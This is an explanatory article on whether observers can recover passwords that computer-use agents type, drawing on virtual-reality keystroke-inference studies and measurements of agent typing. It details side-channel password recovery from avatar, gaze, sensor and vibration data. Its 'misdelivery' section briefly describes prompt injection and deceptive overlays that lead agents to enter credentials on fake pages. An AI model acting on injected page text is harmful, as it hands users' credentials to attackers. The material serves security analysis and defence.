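# Can observers recover the passwords that computer-use agents type?

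## How a computer-use agent logs in, and who can watch

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a browser or desktop through actions such as clicking and typing. A browser agent works only in a browser. People use these agents for tasks that software can't do more easily another way, such as filling in forms, copying figures from dashboards and working through admin panels. Much of this work requires logging in, so the agent needs a credential, which is anything that proves identity to a system, such as a password, a one-time code, an access token or an API key (a string that identifies a program to an online service).

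Researchers have recovered typed text from how people's avatars moved in virtual reality, without seeing the text. An agent that enters a password also leaves visible traces. A cursor may move, a field fills up, and software may store screenshots or a list of the actions. Any of these traces can reach an observer. An observer is any person or program that sees part of what the agent does, whether or not it is meant to. Whether the observer can recover the password from the traces depends first on how the agent works and where its parts run.

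### The loop

The AI model in a computer-use agent receives a view of the screen and returns a request, which separate software carries out. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, describes this process as a five-step cycle that repeats until the task is complete. The agent captures a screenshot or a description of the page, combines it with the user's instructions and its own history, reasons about what to do next, issues a command such as a click, and observes the effect.

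The AI companies' developer documentation describes the same pattern. In Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a developer's application sends the model, Claude, a task and a set of 17 possible actions. Claude replies with one or more actions, which the application performs in order on a machine the developer controls. The application then returns the results, including any new screenshot, and the process repeats until Claude replies without requesting an action. The action for entering text, `type`, takes only the literal string as input, and the application enters it wherever the keyboard focus is. One reply can include a click, text to type and a request for a screenshot, so Claude can select a field and fill it without seeing the screen in between.

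OpenAI documents nearly the same exchange. In its example, the model returns instructions to click a search box and type "penguin". The developer's application carries out both, then sends back a screenshot of the updated screen. Google describes a four-step version for its Gemini models, in which the newer models attach a short explanation to each action and a safety system can block an action or ask for the user's approval.

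For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends a variant in which the model writes a short program to operate the interface. One such program can combine many actions, and its code can include the text to be entered.

The parts of an agent often run in different places. OpenAI's *Computer Use Agents in Daytona Sandboxes* (2026) describes an agent whose loop runs in the developer's notebook program, while the clicking and typing happen on a remote Linux desktop. The model runs on OpenAI's servers, and the website the agent visits runs somewhere else. A password used in this setup crosses several machines with different owners.

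### Reading pixels and reading page structure

Agents differ in what they receive at the start of each turn. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) classes the computer-use agents of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as vision-based, meaning that they work mainly from screenshots and act with mouse and keyboard. Other agents read the page's underlying structure. Browser Use, an open-source agent, parses the page's HTML. AutoGen, an open-source framework, relies on the accessibility tree, a compact list of the page's buttons, text boxes, links and labels that browsers also supply to screen readers for blind users.

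The categories overlap. AutoGen also sends its model screenshots with boxes drawn around the usable elements, and *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) counts agents that combine both kinds of input as a separate, hybrid type. One company may also sell both. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* lets Claude request the accessibility tree as text, which labels each element with a reference such as "ref_3". Claude can then use the reference to act on the element without finding it in a screenshot. Reading the tree often uses fewer resources than processing a screenshot. Claude falls back on screenshots where the tree has no useful information, for example in interfaces that a page draws as an image. Playwright, a browser-automation project, offers a connector that works from page structure alone and needs no vision model.

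A pixel-reading agent receives roughly what a person would see on the same screen. A structure-reading agent may receive more, because the page's code can include elements that are hidden or further down the page. Kang and colleagues give the example of a button below the visible area, where a pixel-reading agent has to scroll before it can choose the button.

The two designs also look different to an observer. A pixel-reading agent usually clicks on a field and then enters text. A structure-reading agent can skip both steps by using an action such as Anthropic's `form_input`, which sets the field's value directly. The text then appears all at once, without visible cursor movement. Among agents that don't set values directly, Wang and colleagues found that some paste text while others send keystrokes.

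### A login with a dummy password

Suppose a user asks a pixel-reading agent to renew a library book. The library, the account name "reader01" and the password "Teal-Otter-58" are invented.

1. The user gives the agent the task and the login details. Anthropic tells developers to put the username and password in the prompt, inside labelled tags, if the model needs to log in. The password has now reached the model provider, before anything has appeared on a screen.
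2. The application sends the model a screenshot of the library's login page, with two empty boxes and a button.
3. The model returns a list of actions: click the first box, type "reader01", click the second box, type "Teal-Otter-58", press Return, take a screenshot. The password appears in this list in plain characters.
4. The application performs the actions. The browser displays thirteen dots in the second box and, when the application presses Return, sends the password to the library's server over an encrypted connection.
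5. The application returns a new screenshot, which shows the reader's account page. The model starts looking for the book.

In step 2, a structure-reading agent would receive a few lines of text listing two text boxes and a button. In step 3, the model could output a command for the software to set the second box to "Teal-Otter-58". The cursor might never move, but the password would still pass through the prompt, the requested action, the browser and the website.

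The password also persists after the agent types it. In Anthropic's sample code, the application adds each of the model's replies to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back on the next turn, so the action containing "Teal-Otter-58" goes to the provider again while the agent is searching for the book. The application may also keep a copy in an action log, a stored list of the agent's actions that often includes the text it entered.

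Developers can require the user's approval before an agent logs in. OpenAI advises that an agent should ask just before logging in to a site unless the user's original request clearly allowed it. Google's sample instructions are stricter and require the user's permission before the model logs in to any account. Neither requirement changes who receives the password once the user has agreed.

Some agents don't need to type a password. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with Chrome* describes an agent that shares the login already active in the user's browser. If the reader had signed in to the library that morning, the agent would have no password to type.

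### What the dots hide

The library's password box is a masked field, an input box that shows dots in place of the characters entered. The dots are meant to stop people near the user from reading the password, according to MDN's *&lt;input type="password"&gt; HTML attribute value*, a reference page for web developers. Otherwise, the box works much like any other text box.

Masking changes only how a password is displayed. The software that fills the field must have the characters, and the browser must keep them to submit them. Other tools on the computer may also be able to read them. According to W3C's *HTML 5.1 input type="password" is not sufficiently secure in browsers* (2016), a message on a mailing list of the web's main standards body, some browsers' inspection tools showed passwords that the browser had filled in automatically. Anyone with access to the unlocked machine could read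 them there.

Whether a structure-reading agent can see the characters in a filled password box depends on how its software builds the description of the page. An older test from WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari browser, checks that a password field's accessibility value is dots rather than the characters. An agent reading that accessibility tree would learn the password's length and little more. The test covers only one engine and one kind of description, and a tool that reads the field's stored value directly can still get the characters. In the library example, masking doesn't hide the password from the agent, because the user supplied it in the prompt.

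### Who receives what

The same login looks very different from different positions. The table follows "Teal-Otter-58" to each of six observers.

| Observer | What reaches them | Does the password itself reach them? |
|---|---|---|
| Person watching the screen | The pages, the cursor if it moves, and the fields as they fill | No, only thirteen dots, unless the page or another window displays the characters |
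| The library's website | The submitted form, connection details, and any clicks, key presses and mouse movements that the page's scripts record | Yes, by design |
| Network observer | The timing and volume of encrypted traffic, and the addresses at each end | No, as long as the encryption holds |
| Model provider | The prompt, the screenshots or page text, and the actions that the model requests | Yes, if the prompt or an action contains it |
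| Workplace monitor | Whatever the employer's software captures, from screen images to the agent's own logs | Yes, if the software captures entered text or unredacted logs; usually no, if it captures only the display |
| Another user or agent on the same machine | Whatever the machine's permissions leave open, such as a shared desktop view, a shared browser or stored files | Only dots from the display; possibly the characters from the browser or the files |

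The person watching the screen may be the user. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* describes a browser that opens in a side panel of the desktop app, where Claude clicks and types. Other agents run without a visible window, so a bystander has nothing to see. People can also watch later and elsewhere, since Anthropic lets users of its Chrome integration record browser sessions as animated images to share.

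Websites can collect a lot of data about a visit. Kang and colleagues built a test site that logged key presses, mouse movements, clicks, scrolling and changes of focus, each with a timestamp, along with technical details of the connection. Wang and colleagues recorded similar events, including inter-key latency, the time between one keystroke and the next. The library doesn't need these records to learn the password for its own site, because the agent submits it.

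A network observer has much less information. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work on AgentPrint, a system that identified AI agents from the timing and volume of encrypted traffic between user and agent. Identifying an agent this way falls far short of recovering what it typed.

The model provider may also receive the password. Anthropic states that a session's screenshots and keyboard inputs stay in the developer's environment, but it processes the screenshots and action requests as they pass through, and its general retention rules cover those requests. OpenAI notes that its software kit sends page text or screenshots to the company, and that turning off response storage does not end every form of data retention. A developer has to check both whether the provider receives passwords and whether it keeps them.

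An employer that runs the agent itself may hold more data than an employer that only records screens, since Google advises developers to log prompts, screenshots and every action the application executes. On a shared computer, other local users can open the viewer that comes with OpenAI's practice desktop, which has no password. OpenAI limits the practice desktop to a trusted machine with a single user and tells developers of real services to authenticate each session.

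### Inference, direct reading and misdelivery

A password can escape from this arrangement by three routes, and reports of agents "leaking credentials" often do not separate them.

Keystroke inference means working out what someone typed from a side channel, without reading the text. A side channel is a signal, such as movement or timing, that unintentionally reveals a secret. The virtual-reality attacks use this method. An observer who tried it on the library login would have to infer "Teal-Otter-58" from the agent's cursor movements or the rhythm of its keystrokes, and would normally end up with a ranked list of likely guesses.

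In direct reading, the observer opens a screenshot, an action log or some other part of the session record (everything kept from one run of an agent) and finds the full password there, with no need to infer it. The record can include the model's written reasoning. Jones and colleagues point out that this reasoning often appears in logs and developer tools and may contain sensitive details, and they argue that developers should guard it as closely as secure logs.

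The remaining route is misdelivery, in which the agent gives the password to the wrong recipient. It might type "Teal-Otter-58" into an imitation of the library's page, or into a field that belongs to somebody else. Jones and colleagues, who tested mainly OpenAI's Operator agent, explain that agents often plan from a screenshot, so a deceptive overlay can mislead them, as can a page that changes between the screenshot and the click. Text on a page can also contain instructions aimed at the model, an attack known as prompt injection, and Anthropic warns that logging in raises the risk of a bad outcome from it. OpenAI tells developers to treat typing sensitive data into a form as transmitting it, which is sensible because a page's scripts can read a field before anyone submits the form.

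The routes need different defences. Disguising the rhythm of an agent's typing does not protect a password stored in a log, and deleting the log does not stop the agent from entering its password on a fake login page. The routes also need different evidence. An experiment in which an agent gives its password to a fake page shows that the agent can be deceived, but not whether someone watching the cursor could work out the password.

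## How typed text is recovered from a person's visible movements

A person typing makes a separate movement for almost every character, each to press a particular key. Entering "Teal-Otter-58" takes at least thirteen key presses. Researchers have inferred which keys were pressed with cameras, microphones and radio receivers near the typist, so keeping strangers and their equipment out of the room used to offer some protection.

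Virtual reality weakens that protection. People in a shared virtual space see each other as avatars, digital figures that copy their users' head and hand movements, including when they type. Two research teams presented attacks based on this at the 2024 USENIX Security conference, one for typing on a real keyboard and the other for typing on a virtual one.

### Watching an avatar type on a real keyboard

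Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2024), in *Can Virtual Reality Protect Users from Keystroke Inference Attacks?*, studied people who wear a headset for office work and type on an ordinary keyboard connected to it. Fifteen people aged 21 to 53 each typed about 500 words while wearing a Meta Quest Pro. They normally typed sentences from a collection of corporate emails, and could correct mistakes and take breaks. The observer was another user in the same virtual room, who knew the text was in English but did not know the keyboard's layout and had no earlier samples of the person's typing.

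The researchers varied the data available to this observer. The strongest observer had the original hand-tracking data from the typist's headset, which might require access to that headset or to the server that runs the virtual room. A weaker observer had the three-dimensional data that another user's headset needs to draw the avatar. The weakest had only flat recordings of the avatar on the observer's own screen. The comparison used one participant as the target.

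| What the observer had | Character errors | Word errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original hand-tracking data | 4.7% | 14.2% |
| Three-dimensional data for drawing the avatar | 5.8–7.6% | 18.0–23.8% |
| Screen recording from one viewpoint | 23.7–29.3% | 58.6–78.0% |
| Screen recordings from two viewpoints | 5.0–7.6% | 17.4–21.2% |

The error rate is the number of corrections needed to turn the recovered text into the real text, divided by the length of the real text. The ranges cover different viewing angles. Text recovered from a single screen recording kept almost none of the original meaning, but adding a second viewpoint brought the results close to those from the three-dimensional data.

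Yang and colleagues also report that their attack recognised 86% to 98% of keys for 13 of the 15 participants. That result is for the strongest observer, who has the original tracking data. An ordinary user of the same virtual room would recognise somewhat fewer keys, and far fewer with only a single two-dimensional view.

Moving the observer from 0.6 to 2.4 metres away in the virtual room changed the character error rate by less than 0.2 percentage points. Smaller keyboards raised it from 4.7% to as much as 6.6%. Differences between people had a larger effect. The attack worked best on people who moved their fingers prominently and held their hands where the headset's cameras could see them. It worked worst on two participants whose hands the headset tracked badly. For one, the headset could not locate the pressing fingertip accurately. The other kept all fingers at nearly the same height,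 which made it hard to tell when a key went down. For each of them, about 44% of the recovered words were wrong.

Typing habits also differ too much for an observer to rely on what other people do. When the researchers tested a system on each participant after training it on the other 14, it got more than 85% of words wrong for 13 of the 15 people. The successful version learned from the target's own session, which supplied hundreds of words of English. The shortest sample they tested had 262 words, while a person who only logs in might type twenty characters. Yang and colleagues did not test passwords, and digits made up only 1.2% of the keystrokes in the emails that contained numbers. Their experiment is good evidence that an avatar can reveal someone's correspondence, but it doesn't show that an observer could recover a short random password this way.

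### Reading the motion data behind an avatar

In *Remote Keylogging Attacks in Multi-user VR Applications*, Su, Cai and colleagues (2024) tested whether an observer could recover passwords typed on a keyboard that makes recovery easier. Their 20 participants wore an Oculus Quest 2 headset and used a virtual keyboard in Rec Room, a social app with more than 15 million users. They typed each character by pointing a handheld controller at a key and pressing the trigger.

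The observer was an ordinary player in the same virtual room. Rec Room sends every player's computer the movements of everyone else in the room so that it can draw their avatars, and the observer used this data to recover the typing. The observer did not need malware on the target's headset, equipment in the target's home or a view of the target's avatar. In a further test with two people typing at once, the attack identified 97.53% of keystrokes while the observer's avatar faced a wall.

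Each participant in the main experiment typed 20 passwords, 15 English sentences, and 30 strings of digits that stood in for card numbers. The passwords had 10 to 17 characters and combined English words with digits and punctuation, like "Teal-Otter-58". A researcher watched for mistakes and asked participants to retype any prompt they got wrong. The team discarded the few trials in which the number of clicks did not match the prompt.

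The attack identified 97.62% of the remaining 22,092 keystrokes at the first guess. The rate was 98.16% for sentences, 97.42% for passwords and 96.78% for digits. These rates are for single characters, so the chance of getting a whole password right is lower. If errors occur independently, a rate of 97.42% per character gives about a 71% chance of recovering a thirteen-character password at the first attempt. A few more guesses would raise that chance.

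Several conditions lowered the accuracy, most of them only a little:

- Rec Room compresses the motion data, which makes positions slightly inexact, and some hand positions arrive late.
- Keys further from the user look smaller and are harder to tell apart. Accuracy fell from 98.6% for the nearest row to 96.12% for the row of digits.
- When the researchers randomly removed 20% of the network data, accuracy fell to 94.97%.
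- When they decoded only part of the motion data, accuracy fell to 68.07%, although in this version the observer also had samples of the target's typing to learn from.

Typing speed had no significant effect. Even the fastest fifth of clicks took at least a quarter of a second, and the app sent 15 to 20 updates a second, so the observer received several positions for each click.

Su and colleagues repeated the attack on three apps besides Rec Room, with three participants each, and identified 98% to 99% of keystrokes. They also examined 30 multi-user apps and found 18 that offer a virtual keyboard and send users' movements over the internet. Encrypting the traffic would not be enough to protect users, because the observer's own software has to decrypt the movements to draw the avatars.

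### Eyes, heads, controllers and laptop cases

Other studies recovered text from signals that people are less likely to associate with typing. On Apple's Vision Pro headset, a user can type by looking at a key and confirming with a finger gesture. The user's Persona, a lifelike avatar for video calls, reproduces these eye movements. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) showed in *GAZEploit* that a video of the Persona could reveal what the user typed. They tested 30 people, 23 of whom entered passwords, PINs, web addresses and messages during Zoom calls.

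Gaze was a much less precise signal than the controller movements in Rec Room. The first guess was right for 34.6% of password characters and 38.7% of message characters. The right character was among the top five guesses 77.0% of the time for passwords and 92.1% of the time for messages. Accuracy for single characters rose by about ten percentage points over the first few sentences that participants typed, probably because their eye movements became more regular with practice.

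Head movements can also reveal what a person types. *Going through the motions* (Slocum, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes TyPose, a system that runs as a background app on the headset and needs no special permission. When TyPose was trained on data from several users, its five best guesses included the correct word 82% of the time, or 92% when the researchers tailored it to one person. However, according to Wang, Zhan and colleagues, the participants typed random sequences from a pool of only 60 words, which made the test easier. Five random picks would include the right word about 8% of the time, so head movements clearly helped, but the result does not show how well the system would handle open-ended text.

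TyPose and *Privacy Leakage via Unrestricted Motion-Position Sensors in the Age of Virtual Reality* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) both assume an observer with software access to the target's device. Wu's team built malicious programs and websites that read the position and motion sensors in headsets and controllers, most of which required no permission. Across two VR systems and four keyboards, they identified more than 89.7% of keystrokes without earlier samples from the user. They recovered up to 84.9% of passwords within three attempts.

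Many VR controllers emit infrared light so that the headset can track them. Ni, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Non-intrusive and Unconstrained Keystroke Inference in VR Platforms via Infrared Side Channel*, used this light to infer what people typed. Their system, VRecKey, needed no software on the target's device, but it did need sensors in the room, which were placed two to four metres from the user. Its first guess was right for 85.8% of characters and 81.7% of words, and one of its first three guesses was right for 94.2% of characters and 90.5% of words.

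The most recent of these studies, *Et Tu, MacBook?* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026), used a motion sensor in recent MacBooks that also registers the vibration from each key press. The researchers found that a program running in the owner's normal login session could read this sensor without asking for permission. They trained their system on seven people and tested it on three others, who used different laptops and typed at a café table, on a lap and on a mattress. Each typed 15 random passwords of eight to ten letters and digits. The system's five best guesses included the complete password in 39 of 45 cases (86.7%). The paper's introduction gives a character accuracy of 94.0% for passwords, but the detailed results show that this figure covers passwords and sentences combined, and that accuracy for passwords alone was 90.1%.

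An observer may have only the timing of keystrokes. Yang and colleagues describe a 2001 study in which Dawn Song and colleagues examined SSH, a system for logging in to remote computers over an encrypted connection. In interactive use, SSH sent a separate packet for every keystroke, so someone watching the encrypted traffic could estimate a password's length from the number of packets and narrow down its content from the gaps between them. Timing is a weaker clue than movement because many pairs of keys can produce the same gap. As He and colleagues point out, timing attacks need a list of likely words or passwords to choose from, and they work less well on random secrets. They also fail when software collects the text and sends it all at once.

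### Why words are easier than passwords

An observer who recovers most of the letters in an English sentence can often guess the rest. The recovered characters of a random password don't help the observer guess the others, and the login fails if one character is wrong. Four of the studies give results for both kinds of text.

| Study | Signal | Ordinary text | Passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Controller movements sent to other players | 98.16% of characters | 97.42% of characters |
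| Wang, Zhan and colleagues | Eye movements of an avatar | 92.1% of characters within five guesses | 77.0% of characters within five guesses |
| Wu and colleagues | Headset and controller sensors | 87.1% of words | Up to 84.9% of whole passwords within three attempts |
| He and colleagues | Vibrations in a laptop's case | 94.7% of characters | 90.1% of characters; 86.7% of whole passwords within five guesses |

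The rows measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. They suggest that the predictability of language helps recovery less when the movements clearly show which keys were typed. In Rec Room, controller movements alone identified nearly every key, and passwords were almost as easy to recover as sentences. The gap between passwords and sentences was much wider for eye movements.

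In a study by He and colleagues, the system got 4.8% of the characters in sentences wrong for the seven people who had also supplied training data. Using patterns in English to correct the text cut the error rate to 0.4%. The same people's random passwords had no such patterns, and 6.2% of the characters remained wrong.

A dictionary also helped in the gaze experiments, because few combinations of the likely letters form a common English word. Wang, Zhan and colleagues identified 858 of the 1,215 words whose beginnings and ends they had located correctly, with an average of 4.3 attempts per word.

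The researchers also argue that the attack reduces the number of possible passwords of 8 to 12 letters and digits from at least 220 trillion to between 390,000 and 240 million, few enough for a computer to try them all. This claim is harder to accept because it assumes that the right character is always among five candidates for each position. If that is true for 77% of characters, and errors are independent, it would be true of every character in only about 12% of eight-character passwords and 4% of twelve-character ones. The researchers tested six-digit PINs more directly, recovering 8.3% at the first attempt and 25.0% within 32 attempts.

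Login pages usually limit the number of guesses, so the most useful guide to the risk for an online account is how often an observer recovers the whole password within a few attempts. The strongest such evidence comes from Wu and colleagues and from He and colleagues. In both studies, the observer had a program or web page reading sensors on the target's own device. The MacBook test also covered only unaccented letters and digits, and its system was not trained to recognise the hyphens in "Teal-Otter-58".

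### What the attacks depend on

The attacks on movement use different equipment but rely on the same three conditions. The person makes a separate movement for each character, the movement is linked to the key's position or identity, and the observer can see enough detail to tell one movement from the next. Accuracy dropped when any of these conditions was only weakly met.

Recovering typed text this way depends on each keystroke producing a separate movement. A Vision Pro user who types the double "t" in "Otter" keeps looking at the same key, so the eyes make no new movement for the second letter. Wang, Zhan and colleagues recovered only 67 of 134 words with a repeated letter, even after adjusting their dictionary to allow for this. Fast typing caused similar trouble on the MacBook. One of the three test participants pressed keys so quickly that the vibrations overlapped, and the system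 got 15.6% of that person's password characters wrong, the worst result in the study. Corrections based on English then made the sentences worse, because some of the errors had already produced valid words. Pasting a password produces no separate movement for each character, and neither does an agent setting a field's value directly.

Movements reveal keys in different ways. A controller points at the key, the eyes look at it, and on a MacBook each key sits at its own distance and angle from the motion sensor. Errors tend to involve neighbouring keys, which are the hardest to tell apart. In Yang's experiment, the observer did not know the keyboard layout, but each key stayed in the same place throughout the session, and the patterns of English helped to show which place belonged to which letter. As a defence, Wang, Zhan and colleagues suggest rearranging the keys for every login, so that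 a movement no longer corresponds to the same key each time, although they expect this to make typing slower and less accurate.

How often an attack must sample movement depends on the kind of movement. Yang and colleagues found that reducing the hand-tracking rate from 60 to 15 updates a second raised word errors from 14.2% to 38%, and the attack failed at 6 updates a second. The controller attack on Rec Room succeeded with 15 to 20 updates a second because pointing at one key after another is slower than typing with ten fingers. Vibrations are much briefer than either movement, and He and colleagues normally measured them about 800 times a second. In a separate test with one person on one laptop, the share of passwords that appeared among the five best guesses fell from 96% at that rate to 31% at 200 readings a second, 8% at 100 and none at 50.

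A coarser signal isn't a dependable defence, however. Slocum and colleagues reduced both the rate and the precision of head tracking, and neither change stopped their attack. Adding random noise can work better but makes the avatar less faithful. In Yang's experiment, a moderate amount raised word errors to 55.4% while the avatar still appeared to type normally. More noise raised them to 71.4%, but the avatar then appeared to type unnaturally fast.

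### What the companies changed

The fixes for avatar attacks mostly stop other people from seeing the user's movements during typing. According to MacRumors (2024), Wang's team reported the gaze attack to Apple in April 2024, and Apple responded in visionOS 1.3 by suspending the Persona whenever the virtual keyboard is active. Apple (2024) released that update on 29 July and added a description of the flaw to its security notes on 5 September. *CVE-2024-40865* (2024), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the flaw as medium severity, at 5.3 on a standard ten-point scale.

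Su and colleagues recommended a similar change, in which multi-user apps would stop sending a user's real movements during typing and perhaps show an idle animation instead. By August 2024, Rec Room had stopped sharing hand movements while a user types in a sensitive field, such as a password box. SteamVR, the software that connects many headsets to a PC, had changed a test version so that apps cannot read hand movements while SteamVR's own keyboard is open over them. An app cannot detect when the user is typing on a system keyboard, so without this change it might keep sending the movements to other players.

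The MacBook flaw, which He and colleagues reported to Apple in March 2026, took longer to address. In May, Apple confirmed that it had reproduced the leak, but it was still working on a patch when the researchers submitted their paper. They recommend that macOS require permission before a program can read the sensor, and that it limit how many readings a program receives.

*VRSafe* (2026) presents a virtual keyboard designed on the assumption that an observer may recover some of the password. The keyboard makes typed passwords harder to infer and can detect when somebody tries to log in with an inferred password. The paper reports that the keyboard is effective against attacks that use password-guessing models, but leaves the protection of text typed by avatars to future work.

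## How agents enter text, and why movement and timing say less

The attacks on virtual-reality users depend on people having to find and press each key. A computer-use agent's model supplies the whole password in a single request, so the agent doesn't have to move from key to key.

In 2026, two research teams recorded the data that websites can collect while agents fill in text boxes. Both teams wanted to tell agents apart from people and from one another. Neither tried to recover a password, but their measurements show how often an agent leaves the kind of trace that keystroke inference needs.

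### Seven agents on a test website

For *FP-Agent*, Wang and colleagues built a website where visitors could book a flight, shop for keyboards and reply to a forum thread. Seven browser agents each completed 1,000 trials, divided equally among the three tasks. The team also asked 56 university students to do each task three times on their own computers.

Four of the seven agents normally used batch entry, putting a whole string into a field at once. ChatGPT Agent pasted with Ctrl+V, even when its browser reported that it was running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. Two agents built into browsers, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, also pasted but appeared to trigger the paste in software. Claude for Chrome set the field's value directly, and the page registered only that the contents had changed.

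The other three agents, Browser Use, Skyvern and Meta's Manus, sent keystrokes. The instructions for the forum task told every agent to type its reply instead of pasting it, and Claude was the only agent that switched from batch entry to keystrokes in response.

The table shows average timings. Inter-key latency is the gap between releasing one key and pressing the next, and hold time is how long each key stays down. The last column applies both figures to the thirteen characters of "Teal-Otter-58".

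| Who typed | Mean inter-key latency | Mean hold time | Time for "Teal-Otter-58" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome, when told to type | 0.56 ms | 0.94 ms | 0.02 seconds |
| Browser Use | 5.31 ms | 10.19 ms | 0.20 seconds |
| Skyvern | 9.52 ms | 11.33 ms | 0.26 seconds |
| Manus | 1.39 ms | 52.92 ms | 0.70 seconds |
| People | 120.43 ms | 97.48 ms | 2.7 seconds |

Manus leaves a very short gap between keys but is the slowest of these agents because it holds each key down for about a twentieth of a second. People type even more slowly and much less regularly. The standard deviation of inter-key latency, the gap between keys, was 79 ms for people and below 1 ms for every agent that typed.

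The agents' pointer movements revealed even less. Each time an agent clicked, the pointer jumped to its target, so the page recorded a single movement, followed at once by the press and release of the mouse button. The students' pointers produced a continuous stream of positions, one of the clearest differences between people and agents.

### Delays written into the software

Skyvern and Browser Use are open source, so Wang and colleagues could compare the timings they measured with the instructions in the code.

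Skyvern types a text of 20 characters or fewer one key at a time, with a programmed delay of 10 ms between keys. If the text is longer, Skyvern enters everything except the last 20 characters at once and types the rest. It would therefore enter "Teal-Otter-58" with 13 keystrokes. For a random password of 32 characters, it would enter the first 12 at once and then type the other 20. An observer who counted only keystrokes would count 20 for every password of 20 characters or more.

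The count can mislead in other ways. Skyvern sometimes typed a text, deleted all of it and typed something equivalent, perhaps because its model had proposed several versions. Manus pressed Delete before it started filling in a field. Both agents added key presses that were not part of the final text, although neither was correcting a typing mistake.

Browser Use's typing differed more from the timing set in its code. The code sets a wait of 18 ms between keys and a hold of 1 ms for each key, but the website recorded average waits of 5.31 ms and holds of 10.19 ms. Wang and colleagues think the browser caused the difference. When a browser is busy, key presses can queue up and then go through in a burst, which shortens the waits between them. The browser also has to update the text on the page while each key is down, which lengthens the holds.

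A measured delay may reflect both a number the programmer chose and how busy the browser is. In the published code, neither programmed delay depends on which character comes next.

### Why another team saw agents typing

Kang and colleagues got a different result with MARK, the logging system they built for their own test site. They sent six agents through seven web pages, 30 times each, with the same instructions. Three of the pages had a box for an email address. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents entered text one character at a time, and the site logged about 40 to 70 key presses. Skyvern and AutoGen also submitted text, but with almost no key presses.

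ChatGPT and Claude therefore appear as batch-entry agents in one study and as agents that type key by key in the other, most likely because the researchers tested different products under the same brand names. Wang and colleagues used consumer products, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude for Chrome. Kang and colleagues used models that companies offer to developers for computer use, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and ran them in a version of Chrome without a visible window. The developer's software can turn the same request from the model into thirteen key presses or one paste.

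Kang and colleagues say these three agents type because they work from screenshots. This is probably only part of the explanation. In the other study, ChatGPT Agent pasted its text, even though its scrolling suggested that it was also working from what it saw on the screen.

The results for Skyvern also conflict. It typed up to 20 characters of each text in Wang and colleagues' tests but produced almost no keystrokes in those of Kang and colleagues, who attribute this to its use of Playwright to act directly on page elements. Wang and colleagues tested a fixed version, 0.2.23, and a different version or configuration might explain the difference.

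Other research supports the view that the surrounding software matters a great deal. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 AI models in the same harness, the software that connects a model to a browser. A classifier could often tell which model was in control from its clicks, key presses and pauses, with a score of up to 96% for the most recognisable model. A classifier trained on one harness did little better than chance on another. A recognisable pattern of behaviour belongs to a particular pairing of model and harness, and it may disappear when either changes.

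Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, reached a similar conclusion from 1,025 recorded sessions in which Claude controlled Chrome through Playwright. Their detector worked just as well without the four measurements designed to capture pausing to think and then acting in bursts, the pattern they had expected to reveal an agent. The way Playwright generates events, such as clicks that barely vary in length, distinguished Claude from people. The researchers expect agents that send input through the operating system to look different.

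These findings are consistent with Lugoloobi and colleagues' result that timing was the best clue to which model was in control, because they mostly measured the pauses between actions, when a model is working out what to do next. By the time a password is typed, the model has already written out the entire string, so the gaps between characters reflect only how fast the software types.

Agents therefore often enter text in batches, but a particular agent may not. Whether it does can depend on the product, the version, the harness and, for Claude for Chrome, whether the user asks it to type.

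### Where the comparison with avatars breaks down

The table shows whether each way of entering text meets the three conditions for recovering keystrokes from movement. The last column covers an observer who sees only the screen.

| How the text is entered | One event per character? | Does the event differ by key? | Can a viewer separate the events? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person types | Yes | Yes, in movement and partly in timing | Usually |
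| Manus sends keystrokes | Yes | No movement; no sign that timing differs | Probably, as dots appear about 18 times a second |
| Browser Use or Skyvern sends keystrokes | Yes, except in long texts entered by Skyvern | No movement; the programmed delay is fixed | Barely, if at all |
| An agent pastes or sets the value | No | No | There is nothing to separate |

Batch entry fails the first condition, however good the observer's camera is. Software keystrokes are closer to human typing because they produce one event per character, but those events have no link to the position of a key. According to *VRSafe*, attacks on people in virtual reality use the relative positions and speeds of the joints in a typist's hands to work out where the keyboard is, and then which keys the person pressed. An agent has no hands and no keyboard laid out in space, so no movement distinguishes a "T" from an "e".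 The pointer doesn't help the observer either, because it stays on the field that the agent has just clicked.

Kang and colleagues recorded more than 150 pixels of pointer movement for the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents on the pages with an email box. This figure is the total distance between recorded positions, so a pointer that jumps adds as much to it as one that glides. They describe the pointer as moving from one click to the next. These movements can show which box or button an agent chose, but they are unrelated to the characters it then enters.

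Agents' typing speed makes individual keystrokes harder to see on screen. A typical screen refreshes 60 times a second, or about every 17 ms. Browser Use takes about 15.5 ms per character, so two password dots can appear in the same refresh. Claude, when told to type, could enter all of "Teal-Otter-58" in little more than one refresh. A screen recording would then show an empty box followed by a full one, much as it would for a paste.

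Scripts on the website can time the keystrokes far more precisely, but they can also read the field, so they don't need to infer the keystrokes.

The remaining possible observers are other programs on the same computer. *KeyDrown* (2017) describes attacks in which one program timed a person's typing in another by monitoring processor activity, or by counting interrupts, the signals that hardware such as a keyboard sends to get the processor's attention. An agent presses no physical key, so it causes no keyboard interrupts. A program might still be able to detect the work the processor does to handle the agent's artificial keystrokes, but that would reveal only when they happened.

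Unlike agents, people type with fingers, and watching those fingers can expose even a random password. *Watch and Crack* (2026) describes a system that recovers passwords from video of someone typing on a smartphone in public. It combines the finger movements in the video with patterns from 2.19 billion leaked passwords. With its help, a modern graphics processor could crack random passwords of up to 13 characters in less than an hour, and user-chosen passwords of up to 16 characters in hours to days.

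The comparison between agents and avatars fails because an avatar reveals typed text by copying a body that has to reach each key, and an agent has no such body. More than half of the agents that Wang and colleagues tested did not produce separate keystrokes unless told to. An observer who sees only an agent's pointer and the dots in a masked field has no known way to recover the characters of its password from movement. Timing needs a separate argument, because delays could depend on which key is typed even without a moving hand.

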